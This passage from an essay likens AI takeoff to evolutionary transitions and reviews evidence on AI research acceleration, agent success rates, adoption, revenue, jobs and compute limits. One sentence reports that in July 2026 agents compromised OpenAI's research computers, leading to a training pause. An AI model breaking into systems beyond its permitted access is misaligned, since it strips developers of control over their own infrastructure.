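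Public scores also omit models that companies have not released. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used some of this non-public evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

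On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, but 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Readers cannot fully check the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI, rather than 2 times, which means AI multiplied its pace by about 1.7. That is just below the lowest estimate Forethought cites for the speedup from automating software research.

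Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it, less than a year away. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a runaway takeoff would require the pace to keep increasing, and one comparison between two periods cannot show that, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new rate.

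### How much research AI can do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work. Running time is a weak measure of progress, because an agent can spend hours on something useless. Counting lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

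A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), includes a more useful measure, how often agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

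The formula used earlier for the rise of algae can turn these figures into a duration. For the shorter tasks, the ratio of successes to failures grew 2.9-fold in seven months. If it kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 90 percent in early 2028, and the whole rise from 1 to 99 percent would take about five years. For the longer tasks, the same rise would take about four years. But these estimates use data from only two months for each type of task. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so some of the gain may not come from better AI.

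The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In September OpenAI wrote that the tasks AI does worst would take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

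1/(1 − *s*)

If AI does half the work, the pace doubles. If it does 90 percent, the pace rises tenfold, and at 99 percent it rises a hundredfold. Even if AI took over tasks at a constant rate, most of the speed-up would come near the end, so a long period of modest effects could precede a quick rise.

The last tasks to be automated may also be the hardest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result is compatible with METR's finding, which covers well-specified tasks, but it suggests that we can't yet extend the four-to-five-year estimate to all research.

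### Adoption and its effects

The number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. Growth was fastest among people outside software development. Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Outside users could buy much the same tool, so the tool's capabilities alone cannot explain the gap. Other organisations may need time to change how they work, though OpenAI's staff also have unusually suitable tasks and easy access.

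Revenue has grown quickly too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which could happen even if no company's own growth sped up.

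The labour market has changed much less. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. That month, Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, a gap equal to about 1 percent of all US jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired and say AI is only a possible cause.

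Kapoor and colleagues expect this kind of lag. They think AI will keep improving quickly and could transform society, but that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit the speed of that transformation. Drug development is one of their examples. If a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test in patients, it would still take six years even if AI made discovery instantaneous. They therefore ask whether testing can also become faster, for example through computer simulation.

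Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in safety-critical fields, where mistakes can kill people. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention. The argument is weaker for AI research, where a company can use a new model the day it finishes training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly expects progress to speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

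In the terms used for the fossil record, AI's takeover of AI research seems to have begun its rise, while its transformation of the wider economy still seems to be in its delay. The takeover of research could be nearly complete before the delay in the wider economy ends.

### Compute, energy and institutions as the new oxygen

Early eukaryotes may have remained marginal partly because the oceans lacked oxygen or nutrients. Computing power and electricity could similarly limit AI, since even an excellent model design has little effect if nobody can train or run it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other resources. The computing used in these runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the limits in about 2031, six years after the March 2025 estimate.

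AI companies advance together, much like the lineages that evolved complex bodies at about the same time. Within four weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Alibaba released models that scored between 156 and 162 on Epoch's index. Access to similar chips may help explain this, but companies also learn from one another's methods, which separate branches of complex life could do far less freely.

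The parallel also fails because people deliberately build the environment AI depends on. Algae may have helped raise oxygen levels, but they did not plan to. AI companies have a reason to fix shortages, and they can do so by spending their revenue on data centres and power stations and by making their software need less computing. Oxygen also had to reach certain levels before large animals could live at all, whereas each increase in computing power can improve AI somewhat.

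Nothing in the ancient oceans closely resembled governments and companies, which can foresee a danger and stop, or change a rule and let AI spread. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research computers, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities, and the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing, so the restriction slowed research much less than the 59 percent drop suggests.

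Facilitating transitions may be a better guide to AI takeoff than oxygen. These are innovations that transform ecosystems only once other innovations have arrived. Similarly, AI may need reliable memory, better judgement on open-ended tasks and reorganised workplaces before it changes most of the economy. Unlike biologists studying early eukaryotes, we can already name some of these missing requirements and watch whether they are met.

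### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Measurements over the next few years could favour a quick rise, a long delay or an inflection, where technological progress stops accelerating. They could also favour one of these outcomes for AI research and another for the economy.

| Measurement | Favours a quick rise | Favours a long delay | Favours an inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ability | Yearly gains on several indices keep increasing | Gains continue, but few of them change how people work | Gains shrink for several years despite heavy investment |
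| AI research | Agents soon do open-ended research as well as routine tasks | Agents master tasks with checkable answers, but people still do the rest | Success rates level off well below 100 percent |
| Use outside AI companies | Productivity growth accelerates within a few years | Use spreads, but productivity hardly changes | Productivity growth rises modestly and then stops accelerating |

Sarma and colleagues propose two more specific signs that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions: AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46 percent covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, so it is not close to the second threshold.

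A slowdown could also be misleading. If governments or companies paused the training of new models, progress on the index would slow even though the technology had not reached its limits. A slowdown around 2031 could come from a shortage of electricity that new power stations would later relieve. Slower progress would be evidence of a lasting inflection only if it continued after developers had the computing power and permission to go faster.
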